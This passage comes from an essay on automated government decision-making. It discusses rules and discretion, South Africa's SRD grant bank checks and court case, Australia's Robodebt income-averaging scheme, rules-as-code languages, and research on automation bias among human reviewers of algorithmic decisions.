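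Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, distinguish judgment from "reckoning", by which they mean rule-driven calculation from data. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, they argue that norms guide decisions but also change through them, as people meet unfamiliar conflicts and find workable answers. If reckoning replaces judgment, people may lose this way of revising their norms. Researchers could test this by checking whether agencies revise their criteria less often after automating them. The South African grant doesn't fit the claim well, because the bank check led to a lawsuit in which a court had to examine what should count as income.

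### The case for leaving the merits alone

Defenders of rules deny that an official fails anyone by not deliberating. Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* that rules allocate power. A legislature that sets a threshold keeps the question of need for itself, partly because it doubts that thousands of officials would answer it well. Suppose 1,000 claimants exceed the threshold, and 100 of them are in real need. If officials follow the rule, they wrongly refuse those 100. If they instead depart from the rule whenever they think its purpose requires, each might reasonably think she is improving on it. But if they correctly identify 80 of the needy claimants and also pay a tenth of the other 900, they wrongly refuse 20 people and wrongly pay 90, making 110 mistakes in all.

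The count treats wrongful payments and wrongful refusals as equally bad. If leaving a destitute woman without money is twice as bad, the rule scores 200 and the officials 130, so discretion does better. Schauer can accept this, since he holds that the case for rules depends on who will apply them and in what setting. He also allows an official to set a rule aside when the reasons against it are especially strong.

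The philosopher Joseph Raz explains why following a rule can be rational even for someone who can see the merits of the case. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a rule as a reason to act combined with a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator do not weigh her decision against their other reasons, because there would be no point in going to her if either could reject it when he still thought he was right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz adds that an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A clerk who applies the threshold for that reason is acting freely, which undermines the premise that applying a rule involves no choice of one's own.

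Raz leaves open whether a directive binds people when it is clearly mistaken, since they can notice a clear mistake without redoing the authority's work. This could help the funeral claimant. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. The sum of a long column of figures may be out by thousands, but nobody can tell without adding it up again. If exactly one of the figures contains a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is obvious at a glance, however small it is. Similarly, an official who learns that relatives paid for a burial may be able to see that the threshold has given the wrong result without reconsidering how the agency should measure need.

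Defenders of rules find their best evidence in studies of human judges. *Noise* (2021), by psychologist Daniel Kahneman, management scholar Olivier Sibony and legal scholar Cass Sunstein, collects studies of unwanted variation between professionals who judge the same thing. In one American study from 1981, 208 federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and proposed sentences. They agreed unanimously on whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences proposed by two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. In a study of asylum applications that a court had assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent.

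In the sentencing study, some judges were harsher than others overall, but about as much of the variation came from judges responding differently to particular cases. All the judges had read the same descriptions, so the offenders' circumstances cannot explain why the judges' sentences differed, even if someone who values fresh judgment might see the differences as individual attention. The judges would have seen more in court than they did on paper, but they might still have disagreed.

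In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that there is no general right to have a human decide. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and rejects each: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for properly reasoned treatment of each case, and harms to third parties. Where a machine is technically suited to the task, he would usually give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

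A model is calibrated in the statistical sense if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of every 100 claimants to whom it gives an 80 per cent chance of having other means, about 80 should have them, but calibration does not help identify the rest. A model that assigned everyone the population average would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell claimants apart. Huq's proposed right also covers due process, privacy and discrimination, and he can also reply that human officials rely on generalisations too. But his proposal would still guarantee the quality of a system, while the funeral claimant's complaint is about her own case.

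### Can the rule-maker answer for every case?

If officials need not consider the merits of each case, accountability could rest with whoever made the rule. Derrida's own text allows for this, since he writes that the decision to calculate cannot itself be calculated. Whoever chooses to automate a benefit has therefore made a decision in his demanding sense, or should have. Whoever made that choice is often easier to identify than the official who handled a particular file. South Africa's Treasury, for example, had to defend the bank check in court.

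*Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics* (Jeffery, 2021), a review of Amoore's book, reports her view that no individual can be responsible for the effects of a machine-learning system, because thousands of earlier interactions, many engineers and other people's algorithms have all shaped it. This is a strong point about who caused an output, but a person or organisation can answer for something without having caused all of it. A minister answers to parliament for letters that she never read, and a hospital can answer for an operation without settling how much of the incision a robot made. Organisations can decide in advance who will answer for a system's outputs, and if nobody has that role, they have usually chosen not to fill it.

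The rule-maker's answer to the funeral claimant depends on whether the rule-maker considered cases like hers. She may be able to say, "We knew that some deposits would be burial money, we could not check them all, and we accepted that some people would lose out." The claimant may think this harsh, but somebody has weighed her kind of case and can give a reason. If burials never occurred to the officials, they should admit that. They are then accountable for a failure of foresight and may have a duty to amend the rule. But nobody has yet considered whether the rule should apply to this woman, and only someone who looks at her case can do that.

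With a learned score, the rule-maker runs out of answers sooner, because she did not choose how heavily each circumstance would count.

### Anguish and consistency

Neither Derrida's account nor Schauer's supports an official who agonises and then decides arbitrarily, since Derrida also rejects the judge who improvises without rules. A claimant has even less reason to prefer such an official. If another official, or the same one on another day, would have decided differently, her agonising has not made the claimant more likely to get a correct answer.

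However, consistency also has drawbacks. *Noise* measures overall error by adding the square of the average error to the square of the standard deviation, which was about 3.4 years for the judges' sentences. Suppose the right sentence is five years and the judges get it right on average. Their overall error is 3.4 squared, or about 11.6. A program that always imposes seven years is wrong every time, but its overall error is only 2 squared, or 4. By this measure, the program has a lower error than the judges unless it is off by 3.4 years or more.

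The measure does not reflect who bears the errors. Scattered errors can fall on anyone, but a rule that treats burial money incorrectly harms bereaved families every time. A system can therefore make fewer mistakes overall while concentrating them on people who were already badly off. But a consistent mistake is also easier to prove and correct. One successful lawsuit against the threshold could change the treatment of every family with a burial to pay for, while an appeal against one erratic official usually corrects only one decision.

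The reasons may balance in a few cases. An open lottery is then at least as fair as a judge's coin flip, and it makes it clearer that chance decides the outcome. But someone must first deliberate to find out that the reasons balance. Hesitating over a hard case is valuable largely because the official might discover something, such as a fact about a funeral. If she can't, because the form has no space for it or she has no time to ask, her hesitation is of little use to the claimant.

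### Relying on what one cannot inspect

Few patients study medicine before taking a doctor's advice, but we do not usually think they have surrendered their agency. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, calls such arrangements a division of deliberative labour and argues that following an algorithm can be one too. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, in which she only knows what to do. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe as one who understands burns. A bank manager who follows a risk category from an inscrutable model can likewise make sound loans. Courts do something similar when they accept another court's conclusion on a matter they feel unable to judge.

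Ferreira considers mere conformity second-best, and he acknowledges its main weakness, which is that people who don't know why guidance is right will struggle to notice where it stops being right. He cites skin cancer software that associated malignancy with the rulers doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions. Even if the bank manager learns that customer reviews affect the model's categories, she cannot use this because she does not know how much weight they carry alongside everything else. Ferreira still thinks that people who refuse all guidance they cannot inspect will achieve less than those who accept it, provided the process works. He suggests judging the process by its results and sees no other way to judge it.

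This argument is persuasive about the official's own agency, and it also shows a difference between explicit rules and learned scores. Any official can understand what an income threshold is for, so a department that wants knowing conformity can get it by teaching officials the threshold's purpose. If an official applies the threshold without knowing its purpose, that is because of how the department has organised the work.

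The argument is weaker from the claimant's side. The patient and the bank manager use the guidance for their own purposes, and a patient who distrusts her doctor can often see another. The funeral claimant did not delegate her deliberation to anyone, and she cannot take her application to another agency. Ferreira notes that a division of labour can be inequitable. Even if it is equitable, the claimant still needs someone who can explain the result, and Ferreira accepts that the builders and users of a system must answer for its training data, its goals and its role. He also makes exceptions where understanding is part of the aim, as in education, and mentions that others have seriously argued the same for legal judgment.

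His comparison also leaves out the possibility that a person could find out what they need to know. He argues that people who follow a malformed process would have done no better without it, because they lacked the knowledge to reach the goal themselves. That may be true of a bank manager faced with hundreds of variables, but an official could find out about a burial by phone in ten minutes.

### When the result is the same either way

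Suppose the agency is right to refuse money to two women because both have undeclared wages. Software refuses one of them by text message. An official listens to the other, explains the refusal and stands by it. Both refusals are correct, so if the first woman still has a complaint, it must be about something other than accuracy.

Much of the dispute concerns results. Schauer, Raz and Ferreira all rely on claims about whether people do better by following a rule than by judging for themselves, and Huq's proposal assumes that machines can be accurate enough. The critics also expect officials to notice when a rule doesn't fit a case, and they fear that norms will stop developing once calculation takes over. An agency could test the first of these predictions by having software and officials decide the same sample of cases, then investigating the claimants' circumstances thoroughly enough to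 see who was right. Somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal, because no experiment can determine that.

No such trial could refute Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because they claim that a citizen should face a judge who shares her position under the law even if a machine would reach better verdicts. A trial could not test Derrida's account either, because he gives no sign by which an observer could recognise a just decision. The argument from answerability is only partly testable. Researchers can measure whether having to give reasons makes officials more careful, but giving reasons may also be a form of respect that an institution owes to someone whose life it is about to change, and a trial could not test that claim.

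An experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported in 1990 came close to isolating that respect. Students worked towards a target set by the experimenter. Some gave their opinion before he set it, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some had no say. The students who spoke too late thought the procedure less fair than those who had spoken in time, but fairer than those who had not spoken at all. People evidently value being heard even when it gives them no influence. An agency could therefore satisfy claimants with a hearing that changes nothing, so their satisfaction would not prove that the agency had treated them properly.

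Moral claims of this kind have to rest on argument and comparison with other cases. Few people feel wronged when a computer calculates their income tax or a speed camera triggers a fine, but many would object if a computer sent them to prison, however accurate it was. These reactions suggest that an institution owes a person more human attention when the stakes are high and when the decision involves evaluating her life. A grant that keeps someone fed has high stakes, even though the agency has reduced the decision to a calculation.

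The duty can also harm other claimants. If human hearings bring more mistakes or longer delays, some people will go without money so that others can be heard. One way to limit this harm is to let software make the first decision and let anyone who objects appeal to an official with the time and power to reconsider it. This would not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who want a person to judge from the start, but it would meet much of the demand for answerability, as long as the official can find out what rule the software actually applied to the claimant.

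## How a written rule becomes code

The drafters of a regulation leave some questions open. Somebody has to answer them before a program can run, and those answers then apply to every claimant. An official who looks up the regulation may therefore still not know what rule the software applied.

In the version of South Africa's grant regulations that Twala reproduces, a person in need of temporary assistance may qualify if she has "insufficient means", that is, if she does not receive income or financial support. To check this, the agency may use her declaration, a screening questionnaire, and a "proxy means test" that consists of database checks and verification with banks. These provisions do not equate income with bank deposits.

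### From "income" to a bank total

Somebody first had to choose an interpretation, because the regulations do not define "income" or "financial support". The two organisations that brought the court case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argued that income is money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support is other regular money the person has a legal right to receive. On that reading, a funeral collection is neither, because it comes once and the relatives do not owe it. The government also counted one-off payments, loans and gifts. The Treasury told the court that leaving out substantial loans and gifts could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant, whose whole budget was R36 billion in 2023/24. Applicants could only infer the government's interpretation from the online form, which asked how much money they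 had received in the last month, including gifts and donations.

The agency needs facts to apply even a broad definition of income. The regulations list the applicant's declaration first, but the agency relied on the banks. Under the April 2022 version, the bank's answer overrode the government databases when the two conflicted. The organisations complained that the later version had no rule for such conflicts, which left the agency to settle them. The public could read that the agency might consult the banks, but could not read what the banks would count.

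The organisations also told the court that the bank check sometimes recorded income when none had arrived, ignored fluctuations and counted money twice when it moved within a household. Suppose a mother earns R700 and passes R650 of it to her adult son. They have an average of R350 each to live on, but both accounts show deposits above the R624 limit, so both lose the grant.

The government databases, by contrast, were out of date. The organisations cited a 2021 report by the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit, which estimated that the agency was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The unit inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how quickly people change jobs, so the figure is a projection rather than a count of wrongful refusals. The Treasury replied that no other method could prove an individual's income as reliably as the bank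 check.

The threshold was much easier to see, because the minister had to publish it, with the finance minister's agreement. In April 2022 new regulations cut it from R595 to R350. Between March and April applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower threshold cannot explain the whole fall, since the same regulations made applications online-only. Because the new figure was public, Black Sash, a civil society organisation, could challenge it in court that June. The government settled by raising the threshold to R624, then the food poverty line.

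The real value of a fixed figure also changes without anyone deciding that it should. According to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026), the food poverty line is now R855, so a threshold that once matched the line is now 73 per cent of it.

The choice of data had also largely determined which exceptions were possible, since a bank total does not show who paid the money or why. An exemption for funerals was left out without anyone having to reject it, and a claimant could not have told from the regulations that it was missing. The Treasury relied on the appeal process to correct wrongful exclusions.

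An experiment on speed limits suggests that programmers still have decisions to make when they automate an explicit rule. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues (2013) gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of a real car on a commute of about an hour and asked each of them to automate the enforcement of the limit. Although the programmers had exact data on both the speed and the limit, their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Someone has to decide whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty. The grant's programmers faced similar questions, such as whether a bank total should include a reversed payment or a transfer between two of the claimant's own accounts. Few claimants would know that anyone had made these decisions, or who had made them.

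### Hildebrandt's single stroke

In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) uses the title term for legal norms or policies that a legislature, an agency or a party to a contract has expressed in computer code. The term also covers scores produced by machine learning, if someone has set in advance the score that will stop a payment. She argues that code-driven law combines "enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

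She compares this with law as written text. A legislature enacts a provision, an official reads and applies it, and if the claimant disputes that reading, an independent court makes the final decision. McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, summarise Hildebrandt's account of how this arrangement grew out of writing and print. A written norm reaches people far from its author, so they have to interpret it. When they disagree, they have to deliberate, and eventually some institution has to settle the dispute.

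Programmers must do much of this work before the first case arrives. A computer deduces results from formally stated conditions, and the deduction fails if the scope of a term is unclear, so programmers have to remove the ambiguity that a claimant could later have used. Hildebrandt adds that they cannot assume the finished code is complete or consistent. She calls the effect "freezing the future", because the program will apply today's interpretation to circumstances nobody has yet imagined. Designers can add a sub-rule for each new circumstance, but she expects them always to lag behind. They can also let people appeal on grounds such as unreasonableness, which brings back the vagueness that the code removed.

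The South African grant fits the claim only in part. A minister enacted the regulations, officials decided what would count as income, and software applied their decision, so the stages stayed separate. But the interval between interpretation and application disappeared. When the funeral claimant's deposit arrived, nobody reconsidered what "income" meant in her case. The courts could still decide what the regulations meant, but they did so years later. Enactment would merge with interpretation and application only if a legislature passed the code itself as law, and Hildebrandt asks whether a democratic legislature could do that if neither its members nor the voters can read code.

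Hildebrandt also asks what happens if people may appeal only in terms that the system can process. South Africa's bar on new evidence came close to that. She predicts that frozen interpretations will lead to more lawsuits and that governments will respond by restricting challenges. The South African case fits her prediction of restrictions better than it fits the order she predicts, because the bar dates from August 2021, before the main lawsuits over the means test.

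Other legal theorists go further than Hildebrandt, and William Lucy has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig (2025) argue in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that code will not replace law and that the practical problem is how to balance the two. They focus on technology that makes violations impossible or very difficult, such as a golf cart that cannot leave its path. On their account, a legal norm guides people who could still disobey it, so a device that removes that choice serves a different function from a law.

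They set aside automated decisions about individuals, and this part of their argument applies poorly to such decisions because a grant claimant can neither obey nor break a bank check. But they also point out that people who make norms in a modern state are themselves subject to higher norms and to legal disputes. So an agency has to respect the constitution when it commissions software, and a court can find what the software does unlawful. Hildebrandt similarly holds that code-driven "law" is really public administration or technological management, and that people can contest its output in court as long as the system remains under the rule of law. A claimant may care more about how long an unlawful program can run before a court stops it, and one in Australia ran for about four years.

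### Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed employment income for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using the annual figures to look for overpayments, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. Its software divided a person's annual earnings evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what she had declared at the time. If she could not explain the difference, which often required payslips several years old, the department demanded money back.

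Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system concludes that each payment was too high by

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450.

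The system calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. Repaying it would leave her with $650 of the $6,500 she received while out of work.

Averaging gives the correct benefit when earnings are steady, and sometimes when they vary. A person who claims all year and earns $400 in half the fortnights and $800 in the rest should receive $350 and $150 respectively. That averages $250, which is also the benefit for her average income of $600. Averaging can also favour the claimant. If she earns nothing in half the fortnights and $200 in the rest, she should lose $50 in each fortnight she works, but her average income of $100 is too low to reduce her benefit. The large false debts arise when people go from a full wage to no wage, which is the situation unemployment benefit is meant for.

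Staff had used averages before, but they could also get fortnightly details from employers. Under the scheme, the department left most of that work to the people it was accusing. It had been examining about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at the scheme's height it started about that many cases a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, published its *Report* in July 2023. It described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the social security legislation. Early papers on the proposal said it would need a change in the law, but the version that went to Cabinet in 2015 omitted this. Tribunal members later rejected debts based on averages. The department neither changed the scheme nor appealed to the level where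 those decisions would have become public.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid because it was based on averaged income. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about $4,000 each. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 people. It agreed to refund that money and pay another $112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

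The software did what officials had asked it to do. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, though far more slowly, and a clerk who telephoned the employer would often have found it. Lawyers deliberated on the central question before the scheme began and gave the right answer. Their advice did not stop the officials who wanted the scheme, and the people who received the letters could not see that advice. Holmes recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. To find the mistake, an outsider would have needed to see only the line that divided annual income by the number of fortnights.

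### Where discretion goes

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and social workers in effect make public policy. They have more cases than they can handle and rules that do not fit all of them, so they develop routines for deciding whom to help and how much. Together, these decisions make up the policy the public experiences. Lipsky uses "discretion" more broadly than lawyers do, to include the choices officials make in practice as well as those the law gives them.

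*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers changed decision-making in government agencies. At first, officials still met clients but entered the facts into software that guided their decisions. Later, in agencies such as those handling Dutch student grants and traffic fines, software decided ordinary cases from start to finish. The remaining staff designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis thought that this applied the law more exactly and left less room for arbitrary treatment. But the important choices had passed to the people who turned statutes into decision trees, and the usual constitutional checks did not apply to them. Bovens and Zouridis also worried about hard cases and suggested hardship clauses to deal with them.

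Designers rarely have discretion in the legal sense. A statute may give a minister or an agency the power to choose, but the programmer who decides that a reversed payment counts as a deposit does so because the program needs an answer. She may not realise that she is interpreting a law. Her mistakes affect everyone in the same position, but she can also correct them for everyone at once.

This account may make automation sound more complete than it is. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) argues that human discretion survives wherever people are uncertain how the rules apply. The idea comes from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an industrial monopoly where rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely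 decide when and how to do it, which gave them power beyond their formal rank.

One example is a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, which Virginia Eubanks investigated. Workers asked each applicant a standard set of questions, one algorithm turned the answers into a score and a ranking, and another matched people to vacant homes. Agencies recorded answers differently, and data collectors judged the same applicants differently depending on the applicants' attitude and the collectors' own ideas of how the system should work. The designers had tried to move decisions from local officials to an impartial ranking, but some of the power moved to the people who filled in the form.

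On online platforms where people do small paid tasks, some of this work falls on the workers themselves. Software checks their output against fixed criteria and may reject good work that differs trivially from the expected answer. In practice, neither the workers nor the people who set the tasks can overrule it. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, whose research Pääkkönen and colleagues use, found that the effort of matching workers to tasks had shifted to the workers and their customers. Workers trade advice in private channels about which answers the software will accept.

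South African claimants might do something similar. A woman who learns how the bank check works can ask her relatives to bring the burial money in cash. That protects her, but if many people did it, the bank total would become a less reliable measure of anybody's means. Hildebrandt argues more generally that people change their behaviour once they know how an institution measures it.

Pääkkönen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot show how much discretion typically survives. Robodebt probably left less than the Los Angeles system did, because its income figures came from the tax office and no one interviewed claimants to collect them. Discretion can also survive without deliberation, since a data collector may simply mark an applicant down for a bad attitude. Her influence is hard to challenge because the official description of the process includes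 no such decision. Pääkkönen and colleagues want designers to look for these points of uncertainty and use them deliberately, so that people can correct an inflexible system's errors.

### Writing the law and the code together

Some governments have tried to make the translation into code more open by doing it earlier. In an approach called "rules as code", legal drafters, policy officials and programmers write an official version of a rule that a computer can run, alongside the ordinary text. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) presents this as an alternative to having each agency or company make its own translation after the law has passed.

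*Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, describes a language designed for translating statutes into code. A programmer copies in the text of the statute and writes a few lines of code beneath each provision, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala lets the code keep that structure. If two exceptions apply to the same case and nobody has specified which takes priority, the program reports a conflict, whereas ordinary software might apply whichever exception the programmer had put first. Merigoux and his colleagues used Catala to translate the rules for French family benefits and found an error in the government's implementation.

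The Dutch tax administration developed RegelSpraak, in which a specialist writes rules in a restricted form of Dutch, with fixed sentence patterns and defined terms. Software then turns the sentences into a program. McBride and Diver class RegelSpraak as a controlled natural language and Catala as a domain-specific programming language.

Either approach would have made the drafters of the South African grant write something like "an applicant's income in a month is the sum of all deposits into her accounts in that month". A member of parliament or a campaigner could have read that sentence and asked how it treated loans and money for funerals before anyone was refused a grant. The drafters could also have tested the rule on the records of a few hundred people whose circumstances they had investigated, to see whom it would exclude. Deliberation takes the least work per case at this stage,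 and rules as code could improve it considerably.

Merigoux and his colleagues recommend Catala for areas of law that leave little room for interpretation and essentially describe a calculation. A family benefit that depends on the number and ages of the children is a good candidate, unlike a standard such as "in need of temporary assistance". Readable code can also mislead, and McBride and Diver warn of "the mirage of human-readable code". Anyone can understand the sentence about deposits, but few readers would guess that it disqualifies both the mother and the son in the earlier example.

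The effect of an official version in code also depends on which version prevails when the code and the text differ. If the text prevails, the code is one interpretation of it, and a court can correct the code as it would correct an official. If the code prevails, the legislature has enacted its own interpretation along with the rule, which is the collapse that Hildebrandt fears.

Languages like Catala help an agency that wants its software to follow the law, but translating the law into code more accurately would have done little to prevent Robodebt. A programmer coding the benefit rules in Catala would have found that they used income for each fortnight and did not provide for using a share of annual income instead. The government's lawyers had already noticed this discrepancy between the rules and the scheme.

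Hildebrandt would begin with "legal protection by design", in which lawyers, engineers and the people affected by the decisions ask how a system may weaken legal rights, and then build the protection into it. At a minimum she wants an effective right of appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, and a legal justification from whoever uses it. She insists that explaining the software is different from justifying the decision. The agency could fully explain its refusal in the funeral case by stating that R1,000 of deposits is more than R624, but to justify it, the agency would have to say why burial money shows that a woman can support herself.

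### The grant in court

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria required a justification of that kind from the South African government. Judge Twala accepted that an agency that pays out public money needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. But he held that the safeguards must be reasonable and fair, and that the government may not use them to exclude people entitled to the grant.

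EWN's *Court rules SASSA's 2023 regulations limiting access to SRD grant unconstitutional* (2025) reports that Twala found the online-only application, the strict definitions of "income" and "financial support", and the appeal process invalid. The bank and database checks were also unlawful, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the winning parties. A summary by the law firm Fasken, *breaking barriers high court declares srd grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), adds that claimants must be able to bring new evidence on appeal. Twala also ordered the government to raise the grant and the threshold progressively.

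The judgment criticises more than the translation of rules into code, because Twala also found that parts of the system had an ulterior purpose. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes him as writing that the ulterior purpose of the online application "has the result of reducing the uptake" of the grant. That sentence describes an effect more clearly than an intention. The newspaper also attributes to the judgment a passage about officials using procedural barriers to stay within budget, but the passage comes from Twala's summary of the organisations' arguments. The Treasury denied any such purpose and said that the online process was meant to exclude people who did not qualify.

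The budget shows why the suspicion arose. The government acknowledged that as many as 18.3 million people might qualify. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, but the 2024/25 allocation was R33.6 billion. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, told the Daily Maverick that the Treasury did not start from an estimate of need when it decided the budget, and that the barriers followed that decision. A government that cannot pay everyone could say so and defend a lower threshold or a smaller grant in parliament. Whatever anyone intended, a verification system that wrongly rejects eligible people saves money and spares the government from defending a choice about who goes without.

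Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, about three years after the organisations brought it. According to Roberts, they told the court that the database checks had an error rate of 33 per cent. The judges have reserved their decision. Meanwhile, according to Sowetan, the High Court's orders have not led to changes in the system. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and, allAfrica reports, is holding back its plan for permanent income support until the appeal court rules.

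If the government loses, officials will have to translate the rule into code again. Under the organisations' proposed definition of income, money for a burial would no longer count, because it does not arrive regularly. The banks would need to know how many months of deposits make a payment regular, and somebody would have to decide whether a builder who finds work three weeks in every ten has an income.

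## What human reviewers do with automated decisions

Agencies that automate a rule often promise that an official will check the results. If an official with the power to override the refusal in the funeral case had checked it before it went out, she would still have had to notice that the deposit might not be income and be willing to act on her doubt. Early experiments suggested that reviewers would usually miss such problems or let them pass. Later field evidence is more mixed, and in some studies professionals improve on the software.

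### Why reviewers go along with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available information. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

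Professionals do better than students, but wrong automated suggestions still make them less accurate. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 80 and 20 per cent.

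A reviewer can also study a case properly and still end up too close to the machine's answer because she started from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. For *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled 3 proposed just over five months on average, and those who rolled 9 proposed almost eight.

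A risk score is more informative than a roll of dice, so it is often sensible for reviewers to adjust their judgment towards it. But they may not realise how much they have adjusted, or that the score has changed what they are thinking about. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk and less to other factors. Similarly, an official who opens a grant file and first sees "R1,000, over threshold" may check whether the amount is right and never ask what the money was for.

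In hiring, reviewers who anchor on a system's recommendation can adopt its prejudice. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with or without help from a simulated AI system. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no system or when the system had no racial preference. When it favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

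Time pressure makes checking harder. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employers expect staff to decide faster with software, although staff must now also assess its suggestions. In an extreme case reported by ProPublica in 2023, software at the American health insurer Cigna picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. They refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, though Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. At that speed, one official could get through all 5.7 million grant applications that the South African agency did not approve in March 2023 in about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work.

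Fear of blame can have the same effect. Officials may let a bad refusal stand because they have then followed the procedure, whereas they could be blamed personally for wrongly overriding one. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Critics of the system attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

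In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that judges were more lenient when an algorithm recommended leniency. Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame they would face if a released defendant went on to commit a crime. This suggests that officials follow a system's recommendations, whether lenient or severe, partly because doing so reduces their share of the blame.

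Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check decisions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work through which people learn a job, but still leaves them to step in when something unusual happens. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the time may explain the drop. A caseworker who no longer interviews claimants might similarly forget which questions would reveal a funeral collection.

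Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested several of these worries in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an online experiment in which members of the public predicted how criminal defendants would behave. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently. For some years, policy debates relied heavily on experiments like this one, whose participants were not judges and had no defendant in front of them.

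### Judges with a risk score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results for 1,891 cases from a trial with a real judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score computed from age and criminal history, feeds into a recommendation. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the score and recommendation.

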